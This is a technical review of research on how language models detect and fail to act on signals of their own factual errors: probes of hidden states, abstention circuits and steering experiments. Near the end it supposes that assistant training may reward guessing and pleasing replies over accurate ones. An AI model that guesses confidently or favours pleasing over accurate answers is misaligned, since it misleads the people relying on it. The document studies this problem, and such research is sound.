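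## Do these signals track truth, or only familiarity?

A detector that predicts wrong answers could be picking up truth, recall or difficulty. The truth reading is that hidden states contain information about whether a particular answer is true. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) takes this view, reporting that a linear probe can separate truthful from hallucinated answers in the middle and later layers of three chat models. The recall reading is that the detector detects whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about a familiar subject. The difficulty reading is that it detects only how hard the question looks, which a different model or a simple text classifier might judge just as well.

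All three readings predict good results on ordinary trivia, because models tend to be right about famous subjects and easy questions. Their predictions differ for less typical cases.

| Answer | Truth reading | Recall reading | Difficulty reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Portland" for the birthplace of the unfamiliar Brenda Johnston | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace | Warning | No warning | No warning |
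| An obscure sculptor's birthplace, correctly recalled | No warning | No warning | Warning |

### Errors that come from a real association

Cheang and colleagues argue that these signals reflect recall rather than truth, because a strong association, such as Obama's with Chicago, can produce both true and false statements. Their example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their mistake shows how easy this kind of error is to make.

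The search for such errors used two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which each completed 12,293 sentences about people in Wikidata. The missing part was always a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Chicago example illustrates the idea but wasn't part of the test.

For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If an answer depends on what the model has learned about the person, hiding the name should change the probabilities a lot. They used a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

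JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i when the model can attend to the name, and qᵢ is its probability when it can't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only two cities are possible. If blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is about 0.005.

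An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors were much more common in answers about well-known people. They made up 14% of all answers about the people with the most Wikipedia page views, and nearly 30% of the errors in that group, but only 1% of answers about the people with the fewest page views.

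Associated errors also resembled correct answers inside the model. The hidden states for the names had about the same length in both cases, while those for unassociated errors were shorter, by about 5% in the middle layers. By layer 25, the final hidden states for correct answers and for associated errors had spread out in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. The average similarity for unassociated errors was about 0.5, probably because these states contained little beyond information from the sentence template.

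Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
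| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Training the model to abstain gave similar results. When the researchers trained LLaMA to abstain on 1,000 unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right, it abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors. But it abstained on associated errors (28%) about as often as on questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it abstained on only 33% of new ones.

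Some of these results follow from how the study sorted the errors. Unassociated errors are by definition those that depend little on the name, so attention to the name should identify them. Cheang and colleagues accept this, but regard their experiments on the hidden states as independent support. That support is only partly independent, because information about the name must also pass through those states.

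The low scores on associated errors are more informative. The sorting selected errors that resemble correct answers in how much they depend on the name, but they are still false, so a detector that tracked truth should have recognised them as errors.

The detectors could still identify associated errors to some extent. The 95% confidence interval for the best probe on LLaMA was 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance, while page views and answer probability were useless. The probe could be detecting a weak truth signal or something simpler. For example, associated errors may be more common for spouses than for birth dates, and the probe may detect which one the sentence asks for.

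### Wrong answers when the model has the right one

A defender of the truth reading could reply that a truth check can only use what the model has learned. If LLaMA has learned the wrong father for someone, its hidden states will not mark the answer as false, just as the museum guide with the misprinted catalogue has no reason to doubt "Ghent". On this view, the associated errors show only that some of the model's information is wrong. Cheang and colleagues used one fixed wording for each query, so they can't tell whether the model could have given the right answer in other circumstances.

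In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that this reply doesn't cover. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time over several attempts, then put text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a hard test, and the text, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, advises them to guess if they don't know.

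With these additions, the models got some of the questions wrong. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above that threshold.

The two added texts produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap between the two sets of errors was 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors. Further training as an assistant made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the Mistral assistant's errors had one of at least 0.9. Certainty in wrong answers was at least as high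 in Gemma 2 27B as in the smaller 9B version.

A knowledge check would not catch these errors, because the model does have the knowledge. Only a truth check could stop them, and evidently no such check did. But Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from the models' outputs, so the hidden states might still have contained a sign of the error. The percentages also apply only to errors the model made on questions it could normally answer, when those questions followed a text designed to cause mistakes.

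Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction by classifying errors according to what happens when someone rewords the question. If an error disappears, they call it a semantic illusion, because the correct answer was available all along. *HACK* likewise separates confident errors of this kind from those that may result from wrong or incomplete knowledge.

### What the question gives away

Kazei tested the difficulty interpretation with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 covered recent events, 143 covered well-known older facts, and 153 covered obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The model had probably seen the answers to the obscure questions in training but was likely to get them wrong. Kazei included these questions so that a probe could not score well just by telling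 old facts from new ones.

The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, while four other classifiers used only the question itself. The first used the question's words, and the second used simple features such as its length, any year it mentioned and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the category, which effectively gave how hard a person expected the question to be. The table compares the probe's accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B with that of the best of the four classifiers.

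| Prediction | Question only | Hidden state | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right answer, older facts | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right answer, obscure older facts | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Abstention or wrong answer, all such replies | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Abstention or wrong answer, recent events | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The hidden state improved predictions of correctness by 3 points or less, which is within the normal variation between test runs. It was more useful for predicting whether Qwen would abstain or invent an answer. The model has to begin one of these two responses, so its late hidden states must reflect which. As Kazei points out, correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation.

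Other models gave different results. The hidden state added 16.3 points when predicting abstention in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. Llama abstained on almost every recent question it couldn't answer, so there were few invented answers to compare. Llama's correctness signal was much stronger than Qwen's on other questions. Its probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Abstentions explain little of Llama's margins, which were still 20.8 and 17.7 points without them.

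Llama's signal also carried over between question sets. A probe trained on one of the three sets kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to another, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost all of theirs. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without that stage.

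The Llama results therefore count against the difficulty reading, but they don't settle whether the probe tracks truth or recall. A classifier can learn little about which names are famous from a few hundred PopQA questions. Llama's probe could have a large advantage over it just by picking up a signal of familiarity, even if that signal carried no information about whether a particular answer is true.

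### Changing how a reply begins

Kazei then steered Qwen along the direction that separates abstentions from wrong answers by changing the hidden state once, just before the reply began. For 30 questions that Qwen normally got wrong, a push slightly shorter than the hidden state made 97% of the replies begin with typical abstention wording, such as "As of", but only 30% of the replies abstained. When asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen normally named Luis Llosa instead of Jacques Audiard. After the push, its reply began with "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

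Making the reply start with "As", without changing the hidden state, made the model abstain in 37% of cases. So pushing the hidden state seems to have worked mainly by determining the first word.

Pushing Qwen away from abstention turned 77% of its abstentions into wrong answers. On questions it normally answered correctly, 93% of its answers were still right. Pushing it towards abstention on those same questions did more damage, although more than half of the replies still gave the correct fact after the new opening. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, and what follows depends largely on whether Qwen has the fact. The direction may not reflect missing knowledge, because Qwen abstained only on recent events and could have been reacting to the date.

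Kazei found no comparable effect from steering along the direction that best predicted correctness. On 30 questions that Qwen normally got wrong, the strongest push either way made 17% of the answers correct. Most of the changes came from the same few questions, where Qwen had already been close to the right answer. If the direction represented truth in a form that Qwen used, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

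Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marks invented answers and found none. The search can't rule out such a signal, since the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in Qwen's hidden states. Kazei's probes are also limited because they all use the hidden state from before the reply, when the model has not yet written an answer to check. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself.

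### What the answer and other models give away

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) compared a probe that uses the answer with information visible from outside the model. They built a strong detector from the question, the answer, the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the agreement between repeated answers, then measured how much the hidden states added.

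In one task, a model had to give the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.971 to 0.975. On a multiple-choice cybersecurity test, it raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808. The gains for a Qwen model were also small but positive.

The first task left almost no room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the catalogue numbers in the answer reached 0.983, so the multiple-choice result is a better guide to what hidden states can add. Even there, a small gain doesn't show that hidden states lack information about truth, because the model computes both its token probabilities and its answer from them. It does mean that a hidden-state probe's high AUROC may reflect information available without looking inside the model.

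Some of that information is also available to other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each of them had answered correctly. When shown Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could produce more of the right answers. Qwen lost this advantage when the answers were removed, but even then neither model was much better than the other at predicting its own errors.

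*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) went further and probed a model that had generated none of the text. This observer model read source passages, a question and another model's response, and a probe on its hidden states predicted whether the passages supported the response. Across four observers, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 responses from six models.

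The observers were much worse when asked directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. This comparison used a single prompt that the researchers hadn't tuned for each model, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Still, it suggests that a model's hidden states can contain a comparison between a statement and evidence even when its verdict doesn't reflect that comparison.

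That is closer to checking truth than recognising a name is. But the observer was given the evidence, and the probe tested only whether the response agreed with it. If the passages came from the misprinted catalogue, "She was born in Ghent" would pass.

### Separating a model's own knowledge from difficulty

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that being able to predict a model's errors from other models does not show that its hidden states contain only the difficulty of the question. They trained probes to predict a model's errors from hidden states at the end of the question, taken either from that model or from another model given the same question. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

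On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over another model's in predicting its errors. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other's errors by detecting whether the first model would answer correctly.

The researchers then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for every model and dataset, but none in maths. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is where Geva and colleagues locate recall.

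The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, any information in the other model's hidden states about what that model knows points to the wrong prediction, which makes that model's probe look worse. But if hidden states contained only the difficulty of the question, there should have been no consistent advantage. The contrast with maths also fits the recall interpretation, since models differ in which facts they have learned, while a hard calculation tends to be hard for all of them.

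### Evidence for a truth signal

The best evidence that these signals track truth comes from tests in which familiarity and difficulty don't predict the answer. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* revised the true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell had used, some of which were absurdly false, such as one about flying zebras. The model assigned the new false statements about the same probability as the true ones, or higher. A probe on Llama 2 7B still classified 77% of the new statements correctly on average, compared with 83% of the originals. On the older OPT-6.7B, accuracy was lower, at 65% or less. Llama's hidden states therefore contained some information about truth that a sentence's overall plausibility didn't explain.

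The same study then ran a harder test, which asked each model questions from part of TriviaQA ten times each and kept those the model got right about half the time. The right and wrong answers then share the same subjects and difficulty, so a probe that detects only those should score 50%. Average accuracy at the best layers was just under 60% for both models. This advantage is small, and it was measured on the models' own answers, which a truth check would have to assess.

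*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a clearer signal in a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. It took replies that hadn't stated an answer after 48 tokens and tested whether the hidden states at that point predicted if the eventual answer would be correct. They did so with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier using the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 replies were wrong, and a language model trained to read the same text did better than the word classifier. But the hidden states also predicted which of two replies to the same question was right, which the question's difficulty can't explain. They may have reflected how well the reply was going, since it didn't yet contain an answer to assess.

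### Which kind of check do the results support?

The recall reading explains more of the evidence than either alternative. It predicts both the sharp drop on associated errors and the finding that a model's own hidden states have an advantage on factual questions but not in maths. The difficulty reading doesn't explain these two results, though it does explain much of many high scores, especially when researchers train and test a probe on similar questions.

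A signal of recall counts as a knowledge check only if it affects whether the model answers. It appears to do so in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing recognition features changed how often the model abstained. Any single feature may have only a small effect at its normal strength, and Qwen seems to have little of this kind of check on older facts. Still, researchers have found evidence for a knowledge check both by reading hidden states and by changing them.

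The case for a truth check is weaker, because the signals that remain after controlling for familiarity and difficulty are mostly modest, and there is little evidence that models use them to hold back false answers. Tiwari and colleagues did find features that changed a model's reply when it had to label a statement "True" or "False", but judging a statement on request is different from checking an answer before giving it. Kazei notes that an earlier method, inference-time intervention, reportedly made models more truthful, which conflicts with the failure to steer Qwen towards correct answers. That method changed many attention heads at once and used questions about common misconceptions, so the two experiments may have tested different things.

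This is more consistent with the claim by Hicks, Humphries and Slater that nothing checks whether the text is true than with their broader picture of a model that produces plausible text whether or not it has any basis for it. When a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its internal state probably contains little sign of the error, but the sign is much clearer for an answer like "Portland". In LLaMA-3-8B, a probe distinguished such errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, yet the model, which had not been trained on when to abstain, made them on 60% of the queries.

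## If a warning signal is present, why does the model answer anyway?

Unlike LLaMA-3-8B, many assistants abstain on some questions. They still answer many that they shouldn't, even though their hidden states distinguish fairly well between questions they should and shouldn't answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* attributes this to competition between parts of the network that favour answering and parts that favour abstaining. The study offers a useful way to measure this competition, but some of its results don't fit its explanation well.

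### Measuring the contest

The first token of a reply usually shows whether the model is going to answer. The researchers therefore collected 17 tokens that begin an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. Their commit-abstain margin, Δ, compares the two groups just before the reply begins:

Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

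The model favours answering when Δ is zero or more, and abstaining when Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In most of the others, the model started to answer and then changed course.

Suppose the museum's chatbot, when asked where Ilse Vandermoor was born, gives "Ghent" a logit of 14 and "Unfortunately" a logit of 12.5, and these are the highest in their groups. Δ is then 1.5, so the chatbot answers. Because the final hidden state is a sum, Δ can be split into contributions from each attention head and MLP sublayer:

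Δ = κ + Σ vₖ

Here vₖ is the contribution of component k, and κ covers the few terms that don't come from any component. The split treats the final rescaling of the hidden state as fixed. In the Vandermoor example, κ might be 0.5. An MLP in layer 10 adds 2, a head in layer 15 adds 1.5, a head in layer 24 subtracts 1 and an MLP in layer 26 subtracts 1.5, so Δ is 1.5. If the last component had subtracted 3.5 instead, Δ would be −0.5 and the chatbot would abstain.

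The researchers measured Δ in ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 and a minimum of 0.64 across all combinations of model and benchmark. So the models had information about which questions they could answer, and this information affected their output. But Δ was still zero or higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

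The benchmarks differ in what makes a question unanswerable, and the models made different mistakes on each. The table gives averages across the ten models.

| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer (unsolved problems, future events) | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage provided doesn't contain the answer | 39% | 22% |
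| MuSiQue | One of several documents needed for the answer is missing | 10% | 42% |

On MuSiQue, the models were too cautious. Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable questions and attempted fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones, which a general bias towards answering can't explain.

### Early commitment and late correction

To find the components that matter most, the researchers multiplied each candidate's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued adjusting them in two ways, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. These two groups make up the circuit,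 which covers a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP sublayers.

In all ten models, the components that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. The running total of their contributions rose through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer or abstain. It then fell sharply on unanswerable questions where the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers on those it answered. The researchers conclude that early components build up a commitment to answer that later components often fail to overturn.

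Lateness alone can't explain why the model answers anyway, because Δ is a sum. A component that subtracts 3 in layer 26 lowers Δ by as much as one that subtracts 3 in layer 10. The later position matters only because fewer components remain that could respond to the later component's output.

The names of the two groups are also misleading. A component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones only discourages answers to unanswerable questions, yet the method would keep its gate open and call it commitment-promoting. A component that contributes −3 on answerable questions and −1 on unanswerable ones would be called abstention-promoting, although it discourages answers more strongly when the question is answerable. The researchers acknowledge that the label depends on which kind of question has the larger contribution, not on whether the contribution is positive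 or negative.

This helps to explain what happened when they removed each group. The percentages are shares of all the test questions.

| Group removed | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer much more often, although the name suggests that it should make them abstain more. It also made them much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question, whereas removing the same number of random components from outside the circuit lowered the AUROC by only 0.07. The commitment-promoting group therefore seems to contain much of the warning signal. The abstention-promoting group seems to discourage answering in general, since removing it changed many decisions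 but hardly affected the AUROC.

Strengthening the components that promote abstention, or those that promote commitment, mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components cut the share of answerable questions declined to 21.0% but raised the share of unanswerable questions answered to 41.8%.

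Multiplying commitment-promoting components by 10 or more almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but doing the same to abstention-promoting components never eliminated wrong answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the abstention signal is too weak on its own. But in eight of the ten models, multiplying that signal by 3 lowered the rate of wrong answers, while multiplying it by 1,000 left the rate close to its original level. Changes this large may reveal little about how the components normally work.

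### What a better reader of the circuit can do

The researchers also trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain. It received the contribution of each component in the circuit separately, while Δ combines them into one number. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than decisions based on the sign of Δ. It wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for Δ. A similar network that used components from outside the circuit did hardly better than Δ. On two benchmarks it wasn't trained on, the circuit-based network still beat Δ by an average of 6.9 points.

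So the components contain useful information that the model's own decision loses. However, like any probe, the network may have combined clues that the model never combines. The gain also varied, from about 22 points on KUQ to 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. Questions about unsolved problems and future events may be easy to recognise from their wording, as recent events were in Kazei's experiments, and the study didn't include a classifier given only the text.

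### A failure of control or of knowledge?

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* describes hallucination as "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure". This seems roughly right for its benchmarks, where models often answered despite an internal sign that they shouldn't. But the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the question about Vandermoor's birthplace. Other people know the answer to that question, so to abstain, the chatbot has to detect that the fact is missing from what it has learned, rather than that a passage is incomplete or a problem is unsolved.

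Some of the failures the paper counts may not be inventions. It describes two in detail. In one, Llama 3.2 3B agreed that data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels the question unanswerable, but answering "yes" hardly counts as making up a fact. In the other, a passage said that many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question was whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not, which is closer to correcting the false premise than accepting it. If the benchmarks contain many cases like these, the 27% overstates how often the models made something up.

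The results may still apply in part to failures of recall. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared two reasons to abstain, using pairs of questions that differed in only one detail. For ambiguity, they removed a detail such as the year from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" For missing knowledge, they replaced a real thing with an invented one, for example by asking who wrote the novel "Starlight Reverie" instead of *Pride and Prejudice*. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for the two reasons had a cosine similarity of 0.163, where 1 means identical. That is low, but well above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model abstain less often on questions about invented things. The two kinds of abstention therefore share some of their mechanism,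 but a circuit found for one can't be assumed to explain the other.

### A weak signal or a badly set threshold?

A model might answer wrongly because its signal doesn't separate good answers from bad ones well, or because it needs too strong a warning before it abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, treat abstention as a comparison between confidence and a threshold, so the two causes can be examined separately.

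Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57%, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, and 10 extra points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

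GPT-4o made poor use of this signal. Its confidence predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, roughly nine in ten answers should have been correct. Instead, its accuracy was 69% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 64% on all of them. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. But a strict threshold can't be the whole explanation, because applied to such a good signal it would have removed most of the errors. Much of the information in the signal seems not to have affected the decision to answer.

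Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high from low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence, while the accuracy of the answers fell only from 59% to 54%. The pushes were at most 6% of the length of the hidden state, far smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments. But the researchers found the direction by comparing questions according to how much more probable the best option was than abstaining, with large gaps in one group and small gaps in the other. This gap is very close to Δ, so the direction may represent a tendency to answer as much as confidence that the answer is right.

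The threshold also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told Gemma to abstain if its confidence was below a stated level, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%. With the best of 20 rewordings, it abstained on every question when the stated level was 100%. The rewording gave Gemma no information about the questions, so the difference must come largely from how it applied the instruction. Training that rewards guesses could also affect the threshold.

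### Reading an answer and writing it

A model can also have information about the right answer and still produce a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) count an answer as readable if its first token can be decoded from the model's middle layers, and as written if that token gets the highest final score among tokens that contain a letter or digit.

The study tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions. A failure counted as readable if the correct token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. Converting middle-layer states directly into vocabulary scores made 23 to 42% of the failures readable. A trained probe gave 27 to 31%, compared with 10 to 15% for a probe trained on random labels, which is about the rate for picking one of nine candidates by chance. These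 two methods and a third, which corrects for differences between layers, all agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures. Whether a model counts as having the answer therefore depends a lot on the method. The test is also much weaker than requiring the correct token to outscore the whole vocabulary.

At the end of the network, the outcome depends on the selection margin:

M = (logit of the correct token) − (logit of its strongest rival)

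If "Antwerp" has a logit of 12 and "Ghent" has 14, M is −2 and the chatbot gives the wrong city. Unlike Δ, M compares two answers, so it measures whether the model selects the right answer, not whether it abstains.

Ruscio and Thompson next adjusted the final hidden state so that its support for the correct token matched the median in the model's successful answers. The correct token then ranked first in 83 to 92% of the failures. A random change of the same size had this effect in less than 1%, and setting support for the competing wrong token to its usual level in successful answers had it in 3 to 8%. This suggests that in most failures, weak support for the correct token mattered more than strong support for the wrong one.

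The researchers had to supply the right token themselves, so this doesn't mean that the models were close to answering correctly. The change also worked on failures that weren't readable. When the researchers matched readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones were 7 to 16 points less likely to recover, although the difference was not clear in every model. Only 31 to 38% of the full answers became correct. The change affected only the first token, and a token such as "San" can begin the names of many places.

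The prompt experiments are better evidence that a model can fail to use what it has learned. For each model, the researchers found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They copied the hidden state from the correctly answered prompt into the wrongly answered one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The model then ranked the right token first in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The models had clearly learned these facts. These questions made up less than a tenth of the total, though the researchers tried only four formats.

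These results correct an earlier version, in which the researchers mistakenly rescaled the final hidden state twice. With this error, the top token they calculated for Qwen2.5-3B matched the model's actual top token only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. They withdrew their conclusion that models fall into two types, those limited by weak support for the right answer and those limited by strong rivals.

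An answer that can be read from the model's internal layers isn't itself a warning. A trace of "Antwerp" in the middle layers could help a truth check reject "Ghent", but only if some process compared the two and acted on the result. Ruscio and Thompson didn't test for such a process.

### Why some questions draw more guesses

Models are more likely to guess about some properties of an unknown person or thing than about others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the difference depends on how the model represents the relation between a subject and its property.

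Some relations are close to linear, which means that one simple formula turns the hidden state for any subject into something close to the hidden state for the answer:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state for the subject, such as a building, and ô is the estimated state for the answer, such as its country. W and b stay the same for every building. The researchers fitted the formula to known examples, then measured how much closer ô was than s to the true answer on new examples. If the cosine similarity to the true answer rose from 0.1 for s to 0.9 for ô, the linearity score would be 0.8.

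They then asked four assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination. The models hallucinated more on the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The relation between a landmark and its country had a linearity score of 0.94, and one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. The relation between a company and its chief executive scored only 0.62.

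A linear formula gives some output for any subject, including one the model has never seen, and that output is likely to be near the hidden states for answers of the right type. Consistent with this, when models gave wrong answers about real subjects, their answers were more often real things of the right type for more linear relations, and more often nonexistent for less linear ones, such as a made-up father for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. In terms of Δ, an easy way to produce a plausible country or constellation would raise the score of the best answering token even if the model had no information about the subject. A warning strong enough to stop a guess about someone's father might then be too weak to stop a guess about their profession.

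Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A simpler explanation is that some relations have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy. The link with linearity held under most of their controls for this, but was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for the effective number of possible answers. The prompt also mattered. In the main experiment, they told the models to answer with a single short phrase. When they instead told the models to answer only if they knew, and otherwise to reply "I don't know", hallucinations almost disappeared in most of them. Linearity may therefore help to predict which questions a model will guess on, while the instructions have more effect on how often it guesses.

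### Four ways a check can fail

A wrong answer can get past an internal check for several reasons, and these need different remedies.

| Failure | What happens | Possible example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | The hidden states contain little sign of the gap or error. | "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace | Better information, for instance from a search |
| Wrong signal | The check registers knowledge that the model doesn't have. | Claude recognises Karpathy's name and attempts to name a paper. | A check on the particular fact as well as the name |
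| Weak signal | The check registers the gap but has too little influence on the reply. | The largest Qwen3 model in the Polish experiments separates invented names from real ones but never abstains. | A stronger link to abstention, or a different threshold |
| Late signal | The sign of an error appears when the model has already committed itself. | The hidden state indicates a poor fit only after the model has written "Ghent". | A draft that the model can revise |

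The signal's lateness across tokens matters more than its lateness across layers. In most of the models that Orgad and colleagues studied, the sign of an error was strongest at the answer itself. By then the model has already written the answer and can at most retract it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found a few replies in which the model did so, but the paper's margin, like Claude's default-abstention circuit, mainly concerns the choice between answering and abstaining before the first token.

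Researchers can tell a weak signal from a missing or wrong one by strengthening it and seeing which answers the model stops giving. If those answers are mostly wrong, the signal contained the right information but had too little influence. If the model stops giving right and wrong answers at similar rates, the change has only made it more cautious. Strengthening the components that promote abstention had roughly this second effect. Wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell by about 10 points, while abstentions on answerable questions rose by about 10 points.

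## Does training teach models to disregard what they know?

Strengthening a warning often just makes a model more cautious, so it matters how training sets the balance between answering and abstaining. The training that turns a base model into an assistant rewards some replies more than others. If it penalizes an error no more than an honest "I don't know", it won't teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer. The model might even learn to contradict information it has if training rewards pleasing replies more than accurate ones.

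### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Most exams give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who isn't sure should always guess. Suppose the museum's chatbot has a 10% chance of being right if it says that Ilse Vandermoor was born in Ghent. The guess is worth 0.1 points on average, and abstaining is worth nothing. Guessing would still have a higher average score than abstaining if the chance were 1%.

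A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, an answer with probability p of being right is worth on average:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

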